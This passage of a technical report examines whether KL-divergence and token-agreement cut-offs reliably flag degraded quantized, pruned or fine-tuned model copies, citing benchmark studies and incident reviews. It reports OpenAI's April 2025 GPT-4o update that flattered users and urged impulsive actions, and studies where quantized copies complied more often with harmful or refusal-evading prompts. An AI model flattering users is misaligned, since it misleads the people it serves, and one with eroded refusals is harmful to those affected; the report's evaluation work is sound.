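Whether KL also indicates the direction of a change may depend on the task. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a small change can spoil all the steps that follow, whereas many different programs can solve the same programming problem. If so, moving away from the original's wording would do more harm in mathematics than in programming. The table shows the correlation between KL and the share of improvements for copies near the original.

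| Benchmark | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.22 | not given |
| GSM8K | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| GSM8K as images | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| GSM8K as images, with written-out reasoning | −0.52 | not given |

Only the last value for Qwen is statistically significant. The signs for programming and the image problems fit the explanation, but ordinary GSM8K shows no relationship for either model. The difference might therefore come from reading images or from long reasoning rather than from mathematics itself.

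Large changes can also lower programming performance. Among the more damaged Qwen copies, KL correlated more strongly with scores on the two programming tests (−0.91 and −0.87) than with scores on GSM8K (−0.61).

### Two pruned models at 0.10 nats

Felicio's two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K solutions and nearly the same token flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points and the other gained 4.8. The copy that lost points came from magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. The other came from Wanda, which also considers the typical size of the numbers each weight multiplies, so it can keep a small weight that has a large effect.

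At the typical conversion factor for mathematics solutions, a KL divergence of 0.10 nats corresponds to about six changed tokens in a 100-token solution. Six changes of wording may be harmless, but a single changed digit can make the answer wrong. KL and the token flip rate don't distinguish between these cases.

The two copies may differ in how many answers flipped, as well as in the direction of the flips. A copy can lose 33.3 points only if at least a third of its answers flip. If the Wanda copy flipped as many, its gains and losses must have nearly cancelled. It may instead have flipped far fewer, in which case two copies with equal KL changed different numbers of answers. Felicio doesn't report the answer flips, so either is possible.

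These copies have the same KL divergence, so under any KL cut-off, including 0.1 nats, both pass or both fail. If both pass, the replacement could be a model that has lost a third of the available marks. If both fail, a model with no measured loss is rejected.

Felicio mentions the comparison in a single sentence, without the original's score, the number of questions or a confidence interval. The gain of 4.8 points could be noise. The loss is too large to be noise unless the test was tiny, so the example is good evidence that a divergence of 0.10 nats can accompany severe damage. It doesn't show how often this happens. None of the 69 quantized copies showed comparable damage. The nine with a KL divergence between 0.08 and 0.13 nats on Wikipedia articles lost roughly 1 to 5 percent of the original's composite score.

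### How much the near-original result can show

The correlations are very uncertain because so few copies are near the original. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral. Both intervals include −0.5, a correlation that would make KL moderately useful for choosing a copy. Nikolić and colleagues write that the results aren't evidence that the true correlation is exactly zero.

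Their definition of "near the original" is also partly circular. They chose the limits of 0.064 and 0.027 nats so that the correlation below them was not significant, which guarantees the result in the middle row of the first table. They acknowledge that the limits describe only these two sets of copies and aren't meant as general cut-offs.

As a check, the researchers selected copies by score instead of KL, keeping those with at least 99 percent of the original's composite. The correlation was −0.07 across the 18 Qwen copies that qualified and −0.23 across the 22 Devstral copies, again not significant. This check removes the circularity, but copies selected for having nearly the same score leave little variation for KL to predict, so even a real relationship would look weak. When the researchers also admitted copies that had lost up to 2 percent (Devstral) or 2.5 percent (Qwen), the correlation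 became significant.

The paper lists the KL and score of every copy, so the correlation can be calculated for just the copies with a KL of at most 0.1 nats, a popular cut-off. It is about −0.5 for the 23 Qwen copies in this group and about −0.4 for the 25 Devstral copies. KL therefore still gives some indication of quality among copies that pass, mostly by picking out those with a KL near the cut-off.

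The researchers also have a stake in the question because they work at ByteShape, which published 18 of the 69 copies, and KL can make ByteShape's copies look worse than its competitors'. For example, ByteShape's 4.15-bit Qwen copy has a KL of 0.050 nats, compared with 0.033 for an Unsloth copy of almost the same size, but the ByteShape copy has the highest composite score of all 28.

That copy and one other in Qwen's near-original group are from ByteShape. Excluding both changes the correlation from 0.00 to about −0.27 across the remaining 15 copies. This is similar to the −0.24 for Devstral, whose near-original group has no ByteShape copies. Neither correlation is significant, but together they make a weak relationship more plausible than none.

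Noise in the benchmark scores could hide a relationship between divergence and task performance. Two Devstral copies in the same 6-bit format, from different publishers, both have a KL of 0.0027 nats, but one scored 71.1 and the other 69.7. The other 14 copies in their group all scored between 69.0 and 70.0. The publishers' recipes may account for some of the gap, but the paper doesn't measure how much a copy's score varies between runs. If noise made up half the variance in the scores, a true correlation of −0.4 would appear as about −0.3, and 16 copies would be far too few to detect it.

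### Compatibility with a near-linear decline

Helcig and colleagues report that recovery falls almost linearly as KL rises, and their single-point calibration depends on this. That seems to contradict a correlation of zero. Averaging the 69 copies' scores within bands of KL makes the two findings easier to compare. The band boundaries fall at gaps in the data, and the scores are out of 100.

| KL, nats | Qwen copies | Average score | Devstral copies | Average score |
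|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 10 | 72.2 | 21 | 69.5 |
| 0.03 to 0.07 | 8 | 72.1 | 4 | 69.1 |
| 0.08 to 0.13 | 7 | 70.6 | 2 | 67.4 |
| 0.19 to 0.30 | 3 | 67.1 | 6 | 64.8 |
| Above 0.30 | 0 | – | 8 | 44.3 |

The paper doesn't list the original models' composite scores, but the number of copies that keep 99 percent, 98 percent and so on of those scores implies they were about 72.1 for Qwen and 69.7 for Devstral.

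Devstral's average score falls almost linearly as KL rises to 0.30 nats, losing about 2.7 percent for every 0.1 nats. Over the near-original range, from 0 to 0.027 nats, this line falls by only half a point, which is about the standard deviation of individual copies' scores in that range. Even if the line were exactly right, the copy with the lower KL in a pair from this range would often have the lower score.

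The studies also varied different things. Helcig and colleagues' noise experiments show how accuracy changes as one kind of damage increases. Nikolić and colleagues compared copies made with different recipes, and such copies can differ in the direction of their flips even at the same KL. Accuracy can therefore decline steadily on average as KL rises, even if KL ranks individual copies poorly. Helcig and colleagues agree that benchmarks are "a blunt instrument" for models this close to the original.

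The Qwen copies don't fit the straight line well, because their average score stays at the original's level up to about 0.07 nats and only then declines. A line drawn from zero through the three most compressed copies would put the cut-off for 99 percent recovery at about 0.03 nats, but eight copies with a higher KL kept at least 99 percent. This supports Helcig and colleagues' advice not to calibrate on heavily compressed copies. Their experiments also had a flat stretch, but only up to 0.01 nats. The two limits aren't directly comparable because the studies calculated KL differently.

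A low KL also doesn't rule out a large loss on a particular test. Helcig and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-bit copy the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and told them to output only the answer, with no reasoning. The original got 18.1 percent right and the copy got 16.0 percent, which is 88.4 percent of the original's score. They list a KL of about 0.03 nats for a 4-bit copy of this kind.

For the 69 quantized copies, a cut-off of 0.1 nats on Wikipedia articles would nevertheless have worked fairly well as a screen:

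| KL | Kept at least 99% of the score | Lost more than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 nats | 40 | 8 |
| Above 0.1 nats | 0 | 21 |

Every copy that the cut-off rejects had lost more than 1 percent, and five out of six that it accepts had not. The worst accepted copy, a 3.3-bit version of Qwen, had lost about 3.5 percent. A user who can tolerate a loss of at most 1 percent would still need benchmarks to find the eight accepted copies that had lost more, and noise in the scores may have caused some copies to be misclassified. The result covers only two models and one family of quantization formats, and the magnitude-pruned Gemma model shows that a copy at 0.1 nats can be much worse.

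## Whether an average hides the changes that matter

A copy with a mean KL divergence below 0.1 nats may be slightly off at every position, or it may match the original almost everywhere and differ enormously at a few positions. Suppose KL is 5 nats at 1 percent of positions and zero at the rest:

mean KL = 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.05 nats

This copy easily meets the cut-off. But where KL is 5 nats, a token that the original picks almost every time might have a probability of only 0.7 percent in the copy (e to the power of −5). A 500-token answer would have about five such positions. Even if the top token changed at all five, the top tokens would still match at 99 percent of positions, so the copy would also pass the 95 percent cut-off.

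If KL were instead 0.05 nats at every position, total variation would be at most 0.16 at each one, by Pinsker's inequality. The top token could then change only where the original model's two most likely tokens differed in probability by less than 0.32.

### Percentiles, maximum values and results by type of text

Percentiles can distinguish these two copies. The 99.9th percentile of KL, the level that only one position in a thousand exceeds, is 5 nats for the first copy and 0.05 nats for the second.

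The post *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)* lists KL divergence percentiles for real quantized copies of the model. None of these copies meets the 0.1-nat cut-off, but they show how much larger the rare high values can be than the mean.

| Size, GB | Mean KL | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.3 | 0.691 | 0.315 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 17.8 |
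| 34.3 | 0.361 | 0.141 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 17.6 |
| 44.0 | 0.217 | 0.067 | 2.1 | 11.7 | 24.2 |
| 45.0 | 0.164 | 0.056 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 28.2 |

The 44.0 GB copy's mean is less than a third of the 26.3 GB copy's, but its 99.9th percentile is higher. The maximum is even less consistent with the mean, since the copy with the lowest mean has the highest maximum. The post's author isn't very concerned about that maximum because the copy's 99.9th percentile is reasonable. A maximum comes from a single position, so it is a good reason to look at that position but a poor basis for a cut-off.

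Rare large values can raise an average without much effect on performance. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 120 invented facts, then tested it on reworded questions and measured cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of each token in the correct answer. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the training data, mean cross-entropy rose by 60 percent because a few tokens became much less likely. The share of wrong answers rose only from 12.4 to 15.2 percent.

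Over all 12 passes, the median correlated at 0.84 with the share of wrong answers, compared with 0.27 for the mean and −0.09 for the 99th percentile. The experiment concerns training rather than the comparison of a replacement with a reference model, but it suggests that a high percentile doesn't prove harm. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting several percentiles beside the mean.

Estimating high percentiles also requires a lot of text. In a test of 10,000 positions, only about ten lie above the 99.9th percentile. If a serious error occurs at one position in 10,000, a test of that size has a 37 percent chance of missing it. Cutting that chance to 5 percent requires about 30,000 positions, or more if the errors cluster.

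Another remedy is to report each type of text separately. In localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, the 8-bit copy had a KL of 0.069 nats on science questions and 0.466 nats on long documents. In a test with 95 percent science questions and 5 percent long documents, its mean KL would be 0.089 nats. It would pass even though its KL on long documents is almost five times the cut-off.

Measuring KL separately for each type of text takes fairly little data. localbench covers six types with about 250,000 tokens, or some 42,000 for each type if they are equally large. Measuring task performance separately for each type of work takes much more. If one type needs about 5,600 questions for a 1-point margin, six types need nearly 34,000.

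### Accumulation over a long answer

Small divergences also add up within a single answer. By the *chain rule* for KL divergence, the KL between two models' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the average KL at each position, provided the reference model has sampled the text itself. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token answer has

0.1 × 500 = 50 nats

At a cut-off of 0.1 nats per token, each token can be about 10 percent less likely under the replacement on average, which makes a 500-token answer about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation between the two models' distributions of whole answers to √25 = 5. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the cut-off gives no useful guarantee about those distributions.

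A useful guarantee would require a far stricter cut-off. To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1 over a 500-token answer, the KL must be at most 0.02 nats for the whole answer, or 0.00004 nats per token. That is close to the 0.000025 nats that llama.cpp's developers measured between two 16-bit versions of the same model.

KL treats every wording as a different outcome, so a KL of 50 nats doesn't mean that the answers are worse. Suppose the original chooses between "about" and "roughly" with equal probability, and the replacement chooses "about" 90 percent of the time. Each such choice adds 0.51 nats, so ten of them add 5.1 nats without changing the meaning. If the replacement instead lowers the probability of the correct digit in a medicine dose from 99 to 50 percent, that adds only 0.64 nats.

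Top-1 agreement has a similar problem with long answers. If two models agree at 95 percent of positions and their disagreements are independent, more than half of their greedy answers will differ by the 14th token. With 99 percent agreement, this happens by the 69th token.

Real disagreements aren't independent, because near-ties are common where a writer could phrase something in several ways and rare in the middle of a name or a formula. Some answers also contain many more near-ties than others. Suppose the models always agree on half the prompts and agree at 90 percent of positions on the rest. Their average agreement is 95 percent, but at least half of their answers are identical, however long they are.

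Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured how often greedy replies stay the same. Kaya gave three small chat models and their 8-bit copies 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The models continued each reply for up to 128 tokens, and another model judged whether it did what the request asked.

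| Model | 8-bit replies identical to the original's | Judgement changed | Net change in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 points |

Rerunning the unchanged Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 of the requests gave identical text every time, so the differences come from the 8-bit weights. The text of most replies changed, but far fewer replies switched between complying and not complying. The switches went in both directions, and none of the net changes is statistically significant.

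### Refusals

Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of what a chat model does, so a test on ordinary text may reveal little about refusals. Kaya also tested 4-bit copies of the three models, and two of the copies changed in opposite directions.

On 400 prompts written to get around refusals, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. But it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it was no better at recognizing harm. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B didn't change significantly on the 400 prompts, but when its reply already had a compliant beginning, it went on to produce harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. In a sample of these replies that Kaya labeled, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide confidence interval of 6.0 to 33.4.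 Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

An average over harmless text did little to predict changes in refusals. Kaya measured how much the log-probability of the original's replies to 200 harmless prompts fell under each copy, which is closely related to KL. It fell by 0.038 nats per token for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.144 for Qwen2.5-3B, although Llama-3.2-3B changed more on the 400 prompts. Kaya also built a version of Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error of the 4-bit copy. Its log-probabilities fell by only 0.005 nats per token, but it complied 5.8 points less often than the original. No publisher would release such a build, but it shows that refusals can change when this average hardly changes.

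Kaya replaced the rounding errors with shuffled or random ones to test whether any disturbance of the same size would have this effect. The resulting models moved in both directions, with an average change close to zero, but doubling the real errors increased both changes. The effect therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, so two copies with the same number of bits can behave differently. For example, llama.cpp's popular 4-bit format produced no significant change in Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B.

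*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger changes. It covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights each. In nine combinations, quality scores fell by no more than 2 points, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of 4-bit quantization.

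| Copy | Change in text quality (BERTScore) | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

BERTScore measures how similar a text is to a reference text. The first copy's rise of 8.5 points shows that its answers had changed a lot, so a limit on changes in either direction would have flagged it. The other three are better examples of a hidden change. Kadadekar relied on language models to judge the replies, but all nine results held when a second judge relabelled 11,470 of the items.

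In the same study, llama.cpp's popular 4-bit format and its formats with about 5 bits or more changed refusals by less than 3 points in every model. After further checks, however, Kadadekar rejected one of the six copies in the 4-bit format.

The two studies got different results for Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found far fewer refusals with GPTQ and AWQ, while Kaya found lower compliance with GPTQ and no significant change with AWQ. The studies used different prompts and different copies of the model, so their results could both be right, but neither supports a general rule about either quantization method.

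Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 safety questions. The linguists rated 90.6 percent of the original Llama 3.1 8B's answers as safe, and 90.8 percent of the answers from a 4-bit copy made with the QUIK method. An automated judge found losses of 3.6 and 8.6 points with two other 4-bit methods. But QUIK was the worst of the three for Mistral 7B, with a loss of 8.4 points. A method that causes no measurable loss of safety in one model can therefore be a poor choice for another.

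### Long documents, factual claims and other languages

Averages can also hide losses on particular kinds of tasks. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models with five quantization methods on 9,700 examples. Three of the five benchmarks used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and the other two asked for biographies and short stories.

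The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than 1 point on average. But one of them lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score on questions about whole books by 11.1 points, with no similar loss on the other long-input tests. If no other score had changed, that drop would lower the model's average over five benchmarks by 2.2 points, and the method's average over five models by only 0.4. The researchers found no significant loss on the book questions for either 8-bit method across all models, so this drop may partly be noise.

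Losses were much larger with a 4-bit method called BNB-nf4, averaging 6.9 points. On a test of finding facts in long texts in 26 languages, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with this method, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. An evaluator who knew only the average would underestimate Llama's loss on this test and wrongly expect Qwen to do worse than before.

In the same test, the effect varied by language. BNB-nf4 lowered scores by an average of 14 points in widely used languages other than English and 8.4 points in languages with little text available, such as Swahili and Tamil. In English, the three 4-bit methods lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points. With 8-bit copies, changes in all these groups ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.9. Each combination of task, length and language had only 50 examples, so the standard error of a single score could be as high as 7 points.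 Mekala and colleagues therefore grouped the languages, which may hide a loss in any one of them.

An 8-bit copy of a model can perform worse than a 4-bit copy. *OWL* (2025), a study of how well models recall literature across languages, found that an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 25 points on translated passages it was unlikely to have seen, while a 4-bit copy often matched the original.

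Factual accuracy changed less. When the models wrote biographies, the 8-bit copies stayed within 1 point of the originals on a test of truthful claims, and the 4-bit copies lost 1.3 to 2.1 points. Most of the loss came from answers that made no checkable claim. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of such answers rose from 29 to 52 percent with BNB-nf4. Users would probably notice that the model had become evasive, but the small fall in the average score doesn't show this.

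Agents can have the same kind of problem. One Kimi K2 host passed Moonshot AI's cut-off even though 15 percent of its tool calls were invalid. The cause may have been wrong settings rather than quantization.

### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, can change behaviour well outside the subject of the new training data. In Richter and colleagues' audits, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks made some versions of Llama 3 8B more toxic.

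Ordinary questions may not reveal such changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models that researchers trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The method compares the original and fine-tuned models' internal values on the first five tokens of unrelated text. An automated investigator given this comparison was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

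This is evidence that a change can go unnoticed in conversation, but not that benchmark scores would stay the same. The traces also mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, so the method may work less well on models with more varied training.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version's responses were *sycophantic*, meaning too focused on pleasing the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), they flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

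OpenAI had tested the update on benchmarks of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and had run safety tests that focused mainly on malicious users. Internal experts had also tried the model, and an A/B test had compared the reactions of a small number of ordinary users who received it with those of people using the old version. The benchmark results generally looked good, and the users who received the update seemed to like it.

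Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The company decided that users' positive reactions outweighed the experts' impressions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Average user approval was a particularly poor measure here, because people may approve of a model that agrees with them. That preference probably also contributed to the fault, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

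OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to experts' impressions, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, mentions 500 million weekly users, so a problem that affected one user in 1,000 would reach half a million people.

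OpenAI doesn't report the KL divergence or top-1 agreement between the two versions, so we can't tell whether the update would have met a token-level cut-off. The company also wanted the update to change the model's answers, so a large divergence would have been expected and wouldn't have shown which changes were unwelcome.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

In the second case, the developer hadn't intended to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware and aims for the same quality on each. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in this system.

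| Fault | Models affected | Start | Fix or rollback began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| Servers sometimes gave a high probability to unsuitable tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Software sometimes dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September |

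The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious errors into code. The third came from a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method failed only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The first fault initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16 percent in the worst hour. Suppose accuracy was 20 points lower on misdirected requests. The overall average would have fallen by 0.16 points at first and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. A benchmark with 500 questions and a flip rate of 9 percent has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it would almost certainly have missed the initial loss.

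About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages in that conversation were then likely to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It writes that these evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in question. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

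Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and says it will run quality tests continuously on the systems serving customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method of finding the most likely tokens with an exact one, which is slightly slower.

Anthropic gives no KL divergence or agreement figures for the faulty systems, so there is no evidence on whether a token-level threshold would have detected the faults. Any such test would have had to run on the affected servers and, for the third fault, cover the token-selection step as well as the model's probabilities.

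## What evidence would validate a cut-off

Measuring how often a cut-off passes a bad replacement or rejects a good one requires a precise claim to test and a study of many replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish divergence figures for their faulty systems, and two cases would be too few to estimate these error rates even if they had.

### A testable claim

Nobody can test the claim that "0.1 nats is safe", because it leaves out the models, the text, the use and the size of loss that would count as unsafe. A testable version might be: among quantized copies of open chat models with 7 to 70 billion weights, at most 5 percent of the copies with a mean KL of 0.1 nats or less on Wikipedia articles lose more than 0.75 percentage points of accuracy on customer questions. (This is the margin worked out earlier for the company that answers customer questions.)

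Evidence for this claim wouldn't carry over to new serving software or a new release, which change a model in other ways. The claim should also limit false fails, for example to 20 percent of the copies whose loss is within the margin, because a cut-off of zero nats would prevent false passes by rejecting practically every copy.

### The steps of a study

1. Write down the margin, the acceptable error rates, and the text and program for measuring KL.
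2. Collect copies of many models, made with different methods, most of them with a KL near the proposed cut-off.
3. Add several reruns of each unchanged original, and a few deliberately damaged copies, such as ones with random noise in the weights.
4. Measure KL on one set of texts and the loss of accuracy on a separate set of questions.
5. Choose the cut-off using some of the models.
6. Apply it, unchanged, to the other models.
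7. Count the false passes and false fails among those other models, and report both rates with confidence intervals.

The second step matters because badly damaged copies can make a cut-off look better than it is. Suppose a cut-off passes 6 of 30 harmful copies, meaning copies whose true loss exceeds the margin. If the researchers add 100 ruined 2-bit copies and the cut-off rejects them all, the share of harmful copies that pass drops from 20 percent to under 5 percent (6 of 130), but the cut-off is no better at judging the copies people actually choose between.

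The reruns and damaged copies check the measurements, so they shouldn't count towards the error rates. If an unchanged model fails the cut-off, the test is picking up noise from the hardware or software. If a badly damaged copy shows no loss of accuracy, the questions are too few or too easy.

Researchers should measure KL and accuracy on separate data, because a user will normally measure KL on whatever text is convenient. If researchers use the same questions for both, quirks of those questions affect both measurements, and KL will probably seem more closely related to accuracy than it would be for that user. A cut-off chosen to fit one set of models will also tend to do worse on others.

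Measuring the loss takes the most work. Testing 100 copies on 10,000 questions each requires a million answers, and the sorting would still be imperfect. With a flip rate of 9 percent, the standard error for each copy would be 0.3 points. The researchers could then be confident that a copy was within the 0.75-point margin only if its measured loss was below about 0.26 points, and that it was harmful only if the loss was above about 1.24 points. They should report the copies in between separately, along with how the error rates would change if all of them were harmful.

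### False passes and false fails among 100 replacements

In a hypothetical example with invented counts, researchers have chosen a cut-off of 0.1 nats and test it on 100 copies of other models, with enough questions to classify every copy correctly.

| | Loss within the margin | Loss above the margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Fails | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

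The cut-off rejects 14 of the 70 harmless copies, or 20 percent, and passes 6 of the 30 harmful ones, also 20 percent. Someone who has downloaded a copy that passed needs to know instead what share of passing copies are harmful, which is 6 of 62, or 9.7 percent.

If the copies are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share is about 4 to 20 percent. The claimed maximum of 5 percent falls inside that interval, so a study of this size would neither confirm nor refute the first part of the claim. The second part would also remain undecided, because the interval for the false-fail rate is 11 to 31 percent.

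Tightening the cut-off reduces false passes but increases false fails. The next table adds two other cut-offs for the same 100 copies. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each false fail as 1.

| Cut-off, nats | False passes | False fails | Cost if a false pass costs 1 | Cost if it costs 3 | Cost if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 30 | 32 | 36 | **50** |
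| 0.1 | 6 | 14 | 20 | **32** | 74 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 4 | **19** | 49 | 154 |

Each of the three cut-offs is the cheapest for some users. If the company with the 0.75-point margin rejects a copy that loses no accuracy, it gives up a saving of $1,500 a month. If it accepts a copy that loses 3 points, it saves $1,500 a month on computing but gets 3,000 more wrong answers, which cost $6,000 at $2 each. The net cost is $4,500 a month, three times the cost of wrongly rejecting the first copy. Of the three cut-offs, the company should use 0.1 nats.

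The harm from a wrong result also depends on what happens after the test. If every copy that passes goes on to a full set of benchmarks, a false pass may only add the cost of running them, so a loose cut-off makes sense. If copies that pass go straight into use, the cut-off should be stricter.

The meaning of a pass also depends on what share of the candidates are harmful. In the table below, both error rates stay at 20 percent.

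| Harmful copies among 100 candidates | Harmful copies that pass | Harmless copies that pass | Harmful share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 76 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 6 | 56 | 9.7% |
| 60 | 12 | 32 | 27% |

A pass is therefore much more reassuring for a copy from a publisher with a good record than for an experimental 3-bit copy from an unknown publisher. Readers can't adjust for this difference if a study reports only the share of passing copies that are harmful, and not the share of all candidates that are. The test's error rates may also change, particularly if publishers begin to tune their copies to pass it.

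### Fifty-nine passes without a harmful copy

The researchers might find no harmful copies among those that pass a cut-off. How many copies would have to pass before they could say that fewer than 5 percent of passing copies are harmful?

If exactly 5 percent of passing copies were harmful, each would have a 95 percent chance of being harmless. The probability that *n* independent copies were all harmless would be

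0.95ⁿ

If 5 percent of passing copies were harmful, the chance of finding no harmful copy would be 5.1 percent in a sample of 58 passing copies and 4.8 percent in a sample of 59. A study therefore needs 59 passing copies, none of them harmful, to show with 95 percent confidence that the harmful share is below 5 percent. It needs 93 if one turns out to be harmful and 124 if two do. Showing with the same confidence that the share is below 1 percent takes 299 passing copies, none of them harmful.

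The calculation assumes that the copies are independent, but copies of one model aren't, because they start from the same weights and give low-confidence answers to many of the same questions. If one 4-bit copy loses accuracy on a task, others probably will too, so testing fifty-nine almost identical copies would provide little more evidence than testing one.

Statisticians often allow for this with an approximate formula. If each model contributes *m* copies, and the results for two copies of the same model have a correlation of *r*, then

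effective number of copies = number of copies / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

If *r* is 0.3, sixty passing copies, six from each of ten models, would count as 60 / 2.5 = 24 independent copies. If none were harmful, the upper limit on the harmful share would be about 12 percent, instead of the 5 percent that sixty independent copies would give. Fifty-nine copies of a single model would count as only about three. At six copies per model, the researchers would need roughly 25 models to get the equivalent of 59 independent copies.

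Felicio treats the 54 combinations of model and text, not the 802 copies, as the independent units. It acknowledges that even 54 is a modest number, since several combinations share a model.

### What the published studies are missing

None of the main studies of divergence and answer flips was designed to validate a cut-off in this way.

| Study | Margin | Outcome | Test on models not used to set the rule |
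|---|---|---|---|
| Helcig and colleagues | 1% of the score | Benchmark scores | No, each cut-off is for one model |
| Kübler and colleagues | None | Benchmark answers | Yes, for two rules about accuracy and flips |
| Nikolić and colleagues | 1% of the score, varied from 0.5% to 3% | Benchmark scores | No |
| Felicio | None | Changed tokens | Yes, for predictions about flips |

Kübler and colleagues have the most complete set of controls, with unchanged reruns and clearly degraded copies in the same experiment. They also test rules that other researchers stated earlier, on different models. But they judge a copy by whether its loss is statistically significant, not by whether it exceeds a margin.

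Felicio's registered predictions are a good example of how to test a cut-off, but they concern changed tokens. A cut-off for task performance needs the same kind of test, with lost answers as the outcome.

The copies that Nikolić and colleagues tested come closest to filling in the two-by-two table, with KL and accuracy measured on separate data. Of the 48 copies that pass at 0.1 nats, 17 percent lost more accuracy than the 1 percent margin allows. The confidence interval is about 7 to 30 percent if the copies are independent, but they come from only two models, so the true uncertainty is much larger.

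### The population stability index

Banks have long used a similar rule of thumb. A bank's credit model, or *scorecard*, estimates the probability that a borrower will default. The estimates may become unreliable if new borrowers differ from those whose data the bank used to build the model, but the bank might have to wait a year to find out who defaults. In the meantime, it can check whether the new borrowers differ from the earlier ones.

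The usual check is the *population stability index* (PSI). The bank sorts borrowers into bands, for example by credit score, and compares the current share in each band, p, with the share when it built the model, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

This is the KL divergence from p to q plus the KL divergence from q to p.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index (PSI) and its limits to a 1994 book by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean that the bank should rebuild the model. Lewis didn't connect these numbers to a particular size of shift or to sampling error. According to *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018), a high PSI may lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the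 Federal Reserve, yet banks use the limits without reference to their error rates.

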